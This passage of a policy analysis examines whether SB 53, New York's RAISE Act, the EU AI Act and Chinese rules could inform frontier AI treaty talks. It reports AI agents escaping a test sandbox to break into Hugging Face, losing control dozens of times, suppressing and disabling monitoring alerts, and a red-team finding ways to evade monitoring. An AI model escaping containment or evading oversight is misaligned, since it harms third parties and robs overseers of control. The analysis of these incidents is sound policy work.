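Nobody outside government can yet say how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals each year from 1 January 2027. New York's first report is due a year later. Without those totals, a low number of known incidents could mean that models behave well, that companies don't report, or that the definition of an incident is too narrow.

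There is some evidence for the last of these. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A critical safety incident has to be one of four things:

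- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

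The intruders reached five customer datasets, and nobody was hurt, so the incident doesn't meet any of the first three parts of the definition unless the damage exceeded $1 billion. Whether it meets the fourth is debatable, because the agents were being tested for hacking skill but no tester had asked them to attack another company. New York's definition has the same four parts, so its 72-hour deadline would probably have made no difference.

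The European code is broader because it sets no minimum number of deaths for a serious cybersecurity breach, which developers must report within five days. Yet Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the Union had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, 高 reports. OpenAI might reply that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. If that argument holds, the European rule does not cover this incident either.

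In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). But its own agents had just embarrassed the company, and it was facing much worse than a reporting duty, so the request is better evidence of the incident's effect than of the cost of compliance.

### California sues OpenAI under older laws

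On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. The suit alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law are both general laws much older than SB 53.

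Bonta alleges that OpenAI developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. The state wants court orders to change those practices, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. With two defendants, 200 violations would add up to $1 million, the amount a single breach of SB 53 can cost. The total could be much larger, depending on how the court counts misleading statements made to many people.

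Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, although it had made only 27 of these cases public. No court has tested this claim. The state had served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, so the larger figure apparently came from an investigation, and SB 53's reporting system may never have received most of those cases. If the figures are right, a count based on company announcements would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents.

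OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California's suit singled out one company for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His reply has some merit, because a company that investigates itself and publishes the results gives prosecutors more to quote, and other developers may conclude that it is safer to investigate themselves less closely.

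Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the break-in. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the case concerns ChatGPT and rests on consumer protection law, negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance. The two largest state actions against a frontier developer therefore use laws that also apply to companies outside AI. They are evidence that courts can hear such cases, but they will not show whether a duty to publish a framework or report an incident is workable.

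### Is anyone meeting a duty to monitor?

Monitoring a company's own AI agents is among the most important duties a treaty might contain, because agents used inside the company may act before any outsider sees them. SB 53 requires a framework to cover the risk that a model gets around oversight during internal use, but it sets no standard for how well the monitoring must work. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that it had found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring system OpenAI was using that July.

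OpenAI had also reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and Bonta's complaint cites this report. One of the best-resourced developers would therefore have failed to meet a strict duty to monitor that summer. This evidence is unusual because it was measured, and it comes from people with access to the system. But it covers one company at one time, and no law yet imposed the duty, so failing to meet it doesn't show that it is infeasible. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards.

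### Costs, audits and supervisors

Forecasts of compliance costs mostly concern parts of the law other than the rules for general-purpose models. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that for an average high-risk AI system costing €170,000, compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, or about 5 to 9 per cent of the system's price in total. The Union added the rules for general-purpose models later, during negotiations, so the estimate does not cover them. The Union has also postponed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027, so the forecast cannot yet be checked against results, and it would be of little use to a treaty negotiator concerned with frontier models.

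Data on compliance costs may be slow to appear, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to report what they spend on compliance. But New York will have a figure for the cost of supervision, since it must divide the supervising office's expenses among registered developers.

Audits have a similarly short record. California's SB 53 only requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part, so a developer can comply without using any. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how to implement the law, calls for the state to build its capacity for evaluation and assessment. It describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, which fairly describes the law's purpose but not yet its results.

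The EU's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national authority would be their single point of contact.

China has the longest administrative record. Its internet regulator had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025, so a state can evidently run a compulsory check before launch on hundreds of products. The official lists contain services that passed, without showing how many failed, how long companies waited, or what they changed to pass.

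### Models held back

These laws played no part in the clearest case of a developer holding back a frontier model. In April 2026 Anthropic itself decided to restrict the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. In June the US government barred people who were not American citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, but it did so through export controls, according to CSIS.

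Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, developers must describe how they review risks before deciding to release a model, but no official has to approve the decision. At a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would not commit to automatically stopping a release if a model failed an independent safety test, 張 reports. Nobody can yet cite an American state law as evidence of what stopping a dangerous model costs, because these laws do not require it.

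European regulation has kept at least one model off the EU market. In 2024 Meta withheld an image-capable version of its Llama model from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The dispute was mainly about the use of Europeans' personal data for training, so it shows that a developer will withhold a model over legal uncertainty, but not that safety duties are too costly.

### One developer under three sets of rules

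Consider an invented American developer with $10 billion in annual revenue and a chatbot based on a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose it offers the chatbot in the EU, California and China. (OpenAI and Anthropic do not in fact offer theirs in mainland China.) Its main duties would be these:

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes, under the code | Yes, published in full apart from redactions | No equivalent in these measures |
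| Testing | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Assess catastrophic risks as its own framework describes | Sample answers and refusals for illegal content |
| Before or at launch | Documentation, and a public summary of training content | Public transparency report | Security assessment and registration |
| Incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Stop illegal content and report it |
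| Labels on output | Machine-readable marks | Not under SB 53 | Visible notices and hidden marks |

The EU's and California's rules overlap most. A developer can write one framework, run one set of tests for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and use most of the results for both. The EU also expects it to consider large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. EU and Chinese labelling rules also overlap, although the technical formats differ. Different incident deadlines are inconvenient but don't conflict, because a company that meets the shortest one meets them all.

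For a developer with revenue of $10 billion, a European fine could reach 3 per cent of revenue, or $300 million. The maximum for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, or 0.01 per cent. If the developer had a second model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, that model would be subject to the full European duties but not to SB 53.

Some duties conflict. China requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and a model that avoids forbidden political subjects would be a poor product elsewhere. The developer could still comply, but would probably need a separate Chinese version with its own tests and documents, which raises the cost.

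Access to information is a harder problem. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If the EU's AI Office asked for records of the Chinese service, the developer might have to break one law to obey the other. California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or American national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It does not list compliance with foreign law, so a Chinese secrecy order would not justify a redaction.

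The conflict could also arise without China. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and most of its evaluators are not American citizens. If the US government repeated its June order while such a demand was pending, an American developer could not comply with both the order and the demand.

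## Whether national AI rules can serve as evidence in international talks

Delegates to the CFC talks could cite the American spray-can ban because they had a draft treaty to argue about. In December 2026 governments were discussing AI in several forums, but none of the main ones was negotiating binding duties for developers of frontier models. National AI rules have therefore had little chance to serve as evidence, and most of what follows is about the evidence they could provide if such talks began.

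### Where governments discuss AI

The Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* describes the Council's 2024 Framework Convention as the first binding international text on AI. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote it mainly to govern how public authorities use AI. Parties choose how to address risks from private companies, and they need not apply the convention to national security. The convention contains no computing threshold or deadline for reporting incidents, so a government could join without passing a law like California's SB 53.

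In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI through the Hiroshima Process. Since 2025 companies have been able to report how they follow it through an OECD questionnaire. Governments have also held four large AI summits, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, more than a year before either the European code of practice or SB 53. A delegate who cited either at the next summit would partly be citing an idea that came from the summits.

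In 2025 the United Nations set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel warned in June 2026 that AI was outpacing "governments' ability to adapt", according to UN Geneva's *AI Governance* (2026). Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the next will be in New York in May 2027, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes the Dialogue as a place for governments to exchange practices and national experiences. This makes it well suited to presenting evidence that a national rule is feasible, although the Dialogue cannot adopt rules.

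China is building a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. A July 2026 conference in Shanghai backed an agreement to establish it, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement concerned rules for developers. More recently, the divide between the two countries has widened, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

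### What delegates in Geneva cited

*Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of the Dialogue's second-day plenary, includes seventeen consecutive speeches, from Germany's to Ireland's. Of these speakers, only Ireland's minister named an AI law and said what it had shown. She said the EU AI Act "shows how harmonised approach can help build trust". Her statement comes closest to the Geneva reply of 1984, but it is much weaker because she gave no result that anyone could check, whereas the expert in 1984 could point to cuts his country had already made.

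In New York in September 2025, the European Union said it was eager to share what it had learned through the AI Act (*High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, 2025). Its Geneva statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), repeats the offer but gives no figures for cost or compliance. The Union had little to report, since the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until four weeks after the Geneva statement.

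Indonesia gave the only compliance figure in the 17 speeches, and it was about social media. Its minister said platforms had deactivated 5 million accounts under a rule that delays children's access to high-risk services until they are 16. The minister also asked for "capacity before compliance", which is a reason to postpone AI duties.

China had the longest administrative record to cite but apparently did not cite it. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), Ma called for closer alignment of governance rules and technical standards but mentioned no Chinese AI law. *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), the official summary of China's July remarks, stresses capacity-building and each country's right to choose AI products without taking sides. China would sound inconsistent if it defended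 that right while recommending its own registration system.

Japan cited the Hiroshima Process, an international norm it had launched, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs ONISHI’s attendance at the Global Dialogue* (2026). Rwanda, which had used its bag ban to argue for a plastics treaty, cited its AI policy and data protection law to make a different argument. Its minister complained that African firms struggle to grow "when every market has a different rulebook". Thailand offered itself as a testing ground where governments could try out AI rules together, and Chile proposed an international network of such testing grounds.

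The American delegate said voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security "agile enough" to keep up. In the plastics talks, American officials had likewise argued that countries could act without a common duty.

None of this reached the Dialogue's conclusions. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, the gap between rich and poor countries, human rights, and the need for cooperation. None contains a specific duty for developers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that governments said very little about a forum that could keep AI from threatening peace or security. According to the article, only access to the technology seemed likely to produce commitments.

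### Voluntary promises as evidence

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Trump administration's White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January, so the first auditors will start work before the standards they should apply are settled.

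If all six companies meet the deadline, they will have shown that very rich companies can find auditors within about three months. That would be useful evidence because the European code lets companies skip outside evaluation when they cannot find a qualified evaluator. It would not show that a company with a hundredth of their revenue could do the same, or that the auditors were competent.

Volunteers are also a biased sample, because companies are most likely to make a promise when they expect it to cost them little. A voluntary programme can supply evidence of technical feasibility and some evidence of cost, particularly if the companies publish what they did. It provides almost no evidence of administrative feasibility, because no official has to define a breach, prove it and impose a penalty. Its success could also weaken the case for an international agreement. In 1984 one expert took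 the American savings on spray cans to mean that no protocol was necessary, and a future American delegate could use a successful Accord in the same way.

The CFC talks, however, depended partly on a forecast from producers. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a proposal that slightly resembles that forecast. They want the leading laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

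The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It is 1 divided by the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that gave every correct word a one-in-eight chance scores 8, and a better model that gave each a one-in-four chance scores 4. Under a limit based on perplexity, a developer could not go below an agreed score until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

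Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. The Commission raised the same objection in another field in 1985, that a limit on one source of growth leaves the others free to expand.

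The exchange shows that two competitors can calculate and publish the same number within days, which is slight evidence that a reporting duty is workable. It provides no evidence about whether a limit is workable, because neither company has stopped at one. DuPont changed its position when it expected domestic regulation and had substitutes to sell. OpenAI would similarly gain if its rivals had to slow down when it did, but it has no obvious substitute for a more capable model.

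### Five features of the AI rules

Most of the AI rules have been in force for only a short time. By December 2026 the European duties for general-purpose models had applied for 16 months, but the Commission had been able to enforce them for only four. SB 53 and South Korea's act had applied for about eleven months, and Korea was still in its one-year grace period (Chung 2026, *Korea Introduces AI Basic Act to Promote Innovation and Trustworthy AI Governance*). Only China's registration system was more than three years old. Governments can copy new rules, as they did with FATCA before any bank had filed a report, but FATCA was enforced with a 30 per cent withholding tax. By the next Dialogue in May 2027, delegates should have California's first annual incident totals and perhaps some results from the Accord's auditors.

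Nobody has published a measured cost of complying with the frontier AI rules. The sulphur market gave negotiators a price per ton, and Spain's bank rule produced a decade of loan data, but the AI laws require nothing comparable. A government that wanted to use its law to persuade others could ask developers to report what they spend on tests, staff and paperwork. The request would be easy to add, but probably unpopular with companies that claim high costs.

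Much of this spending is likely to be fixed. If safety tests, staff and reports cost every developer $20 million a year, they would take up 0.2 per cent of revenue at a company with revenue of $10 billion, 4 per cent at $500 million and 40 per cent at $50 million. Results from California's largest companies would therefore be a poor guide for a country whose best developer is small. A treaty could avoid most of this problem by copying California's exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million.

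The duties place almost no burden on industry in a country with no frontier developer, because no local company has to obey them. Such a country is concerned about its officials' capacity and its access to models. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) says that most developing countries lack the capability to build or govern AI. eTrade for all reports that they need help with evaluations and incident reporting, and quotes Urvashi Aneja, a researcher from India, who called oversight capacity one of the least-discussed divides. The example of an EU office with 36 staff offers little reassurance to a ministry that might have two.

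The rules do best at providing text that others can copy, as New York did with California's definitions. But copying also spreads mistakes. A treaty that used the same definition of a critical safety incident would probably not cover another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations has a different problem. By CSIS's count in May 2026, every model above it came from an American company. A treaty using that threshold would have bound only American companies, at least at first. The European Community's freeze on CFC capacity failed partly because it suited the countries proposing it. The 10²⁶ threshold, by contrast, comes from an American order, and the United States would be the country to object.

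In earlier cases, a few governments rewrote a national rule together before others adopted it. No group of national governments has yet done this with a frontier AI law. California cannot easily start such an effort because the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties. Clinton's diplomats at Kyoto were proud of the law they cited, but the American delegation would now represent an administration that wants Congress to override SB 53, California's frontier AI law. The law's results would have to reach negotiators through companies, researchers or foreign governments.

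Finally, the rules may not last in several places. The federal threat to the state laws remains, and the European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk uses. South Korea amended its act within six months of its taking effect, though the revised decree mostly concerns public procurement and support for users and start-ups, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). On 27 July a legislator introduced another bill, which would change the duty to disclose AI-generated content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2026). Such changes may be sensible, but opponents could cite them as evidence that the original duty did not work.

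### Some duties have much better evidence than others

The five features give an average for whole laws, which hides large differences between the duties in them.

| Duty | What practice has shown by December 2026 | What it has not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Large developers can write and publish one, and many did so before any law required it | Whether the framework makes models safer |
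| Reporting incidents | Governments can create a confidential channel with deadlines | How many incidents companies report, and whether the definitions catch the serious ones |
| Outside audit | Outsiders with good access can find real flaws in a company's monitoring | Cost, the supply of auditors and a common standard |
| Labelling AI output | Officials can require labels from a very large number of services | How well labels survive editing and copying |
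| Limits on training | Companies can count computation and calculate perplexity | Whether a developer or a country will stop at a limit, and what stopping costs |

The case for a treaty duty to publish a safety framework is already fairly good. The main objection would be that the duty is easy to meet because it demands so little. A treaty would therefore need to set out the minimum a framework must contain, and there is less evidence to support such a requirement.

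Incident reporting rules could soon provide evidence for international talks. For example, if California announces in January that developers reported 40 incidents and none complained that the deadline was impossible, a delegate could say that the duty works in a jurisdiction with several frontier developers. A total of zero would be harder to interpret, though the European Union could reduce the doubt by publishing its own totals under the broader definition of an incident in its code of practice.

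Outside audits matter most for what a treaty could verify. The European Union's *EU Statement -- Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from a preparatory session in May, argues that trust "cannot rest on self-assessment or voluntary disclosure alone" and asks for shared audit methods. This goes further than California's law. METR's test of OpenAI's monitoring supports the EU's point, because it found weaknesses that a company's own account might have left out. But OpenAI had consented to the test. An inspector whom a company did not want would learn less about its systems and meet more legal resistance.

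Labelling rules for AI-generated content have the broadest record, and a country can adopt them without having a frontier developer. China, South Korea and the European Union all have some form of them, so delegates could compare results from different political systems. But labels do not stop a model from helping with a cyberattack. Governments could agree on labels and present the agreement as progress without regulating frontier models, much as they could ban carrier bags without limiting plastic production.

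No national rule provides evidence about limits on training. The legal thresholds determine which developers must file documents, and a developer may train a model a thousand times above the threshold if it files them. Anthropic's restriction of its Mythos model and the American export order of June show that a company or a government can hold back a finished model. A government that wanted others to accept a limit on training would have to adopt one itself or rely on a forecast of its effects.

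### Did European rules spread?

The best argument that national AI rules will influence international talks is that regulation can spread without a treaty. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) forecast that parts of the EU's planned AI rules would spread in two ways. Companies would sell the same EU-compliant products in other markets, because making two versions costs more than making one. Other governments would copy the law because they thought it good, because the EU promoted it in international bodies, because their companies already complied, or because trade rules rewarded them for it.

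Four years later, Siegmann and Anderljung's predictions have a mixed record. They expected the strongest effect on companies to come from rules for high-risk products, such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers. The EU has postponed those rules, so that forecast remains untested. They correctly suggested that legislators might add requirements for general-purpose models, and those requirements now have some of the clearest parallels abroad. California's safety frameworks look much like those in the European code, although CSIS attributes much of the similarity to the same people helping to draft both.

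They thought China more likely than the United States to copy European law. Since then, American states have passed rules closer to the European code than China's are, while the federal government has moved the other way. They also thought a "Washington Effect" unlikely, because American rules would not be stricter than European ones. American rules are still no stricter, but the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's executive order now appears in the laws of California, New York and South Korea, so a national rule can evidently serve as a template even after it is revoked.

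Supporters of a disclosure treaty could fairly argue that its elements now exist on three continents, and that developers who already write one framework would prefer one set of rules. British banks supported the Common Reporting Standard for a similar reason. The European Union also has leverage because it can restrict a model's access to its market. But the United States has responded to European charges on flights, ships and profits with threats, and the companies most affected by the AI Act are American.

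### Why good compliance at home may not persuade a rival

The United States would have to join any serious frontier AI treaty, and its president does not want one that regulates much. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reports that earlier that month he had said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China.

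Better evidence on cost would not satisfy the condition about China. According to estimates Sunstein cites, the United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if other countries did little. But a government that sees AI as a source of military power may think it loses by restraining its own companies while a rival moves ahead. That government needs information about what the rival is doing, which SB 53's compliance record cannot provide.

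Take the opening section's country B again, with a gain of 1 if the treaty goes well and a loss of 1 if it does not. Suppose now that it goes well only if costs are low, with probability p, and the rival keeps its word, with probability v. B signs if

pv > 0.5.

If foreign compliance data lead B to believe there is a 0.9 probability that costs are low, but B thinks the rival is as likely to cheat as not, then pv is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and B stays out. Even if B were certain that costs are low, pv would rise only to 0.5, so domestic evidence alone would not be enough.

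A duty to publish frameworks is different because B loses little when the rival cheats. Put that loss at 0.1 and keep the other numbers. B's expected gain is then

0.9 × 0.5 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.3,

so B signs. With the full loss of 1 from cheating, the same sum gives −0.1. The numbers are invented, but they show why disclosure could become a treaty duty long before limits on training do, even with equally good evidence on cost.

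Domestic regulators discover breaches by methods that don't work across borders, such as California's subpoena to OpenAI. If the figures in the state's complaint are right, a foreign government relying on public statements would have known about only a third of the incidents. SB 53's confidential reports and national security redactions are reasonable in a domestic law, but they make it a poor way to reassure China.

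### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a way to build a treaty on national regulators. Their system would work as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for overseeing developers of frontier models.
2. Each country writes these into its own law, and its own regulator applies them.
3. A new International AI Organization checks whether the country does this properly and certifies it.
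4. Certified countries refuse imports whose supply chains use AI from uncertified ones, and may refuse to export specialised chips to them.
5. After some delay, a country has to enforce these trade rules itself in order to keep its certificate.

The last step is meant to solve the usual problem that each government hopes another will take on the burden of punishing a violator. A government that declined to punish would lose its own access, so countries could avoid enforcement only by acting together.

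Under this system, the European code or an American federal law could count as a way of meeting the common minimum. The debate would then shift from whether national rules are good evidence to whether they are equivalent to that minimum. Developing countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies on their behalf, which would answer part of Indonesia's objection. International inspectors would normally stay out of the laboratories, so a frontier state would worry less about losing secrets. That matters more now than in 2023, because the US government has barred foreigners from using two American models.

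The tax standards suggest what to expect from step 3. The Global Forum found that nearly every country it reviewed had adequate laws on exchanging account information, but when it checked how they applied those laws, more than a third fell short. A body that certified AI laws without checking how they were applied would probably pass nearly every country.

Step 4 is the weak point. If the United States stayed out, certified countries would have to refuse goods made with the help of American models, which would disrupt much of their own trade and invite retaliation. Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group could start alone and add members later, and that its existence could make a wider agreement easier. The United States and Britain did this with bank capital rules, but they controlled the two financial centres that foreign banks needed most. A group without the United States or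 China would have no comparable control over frontier AI.

The system would also need information that current laws keep from foreigners. To judge whether California or New York applied its rules properly, a certifier would have to read individual incident reports and see what officials did about them, but the two states plan to publish only summaries.
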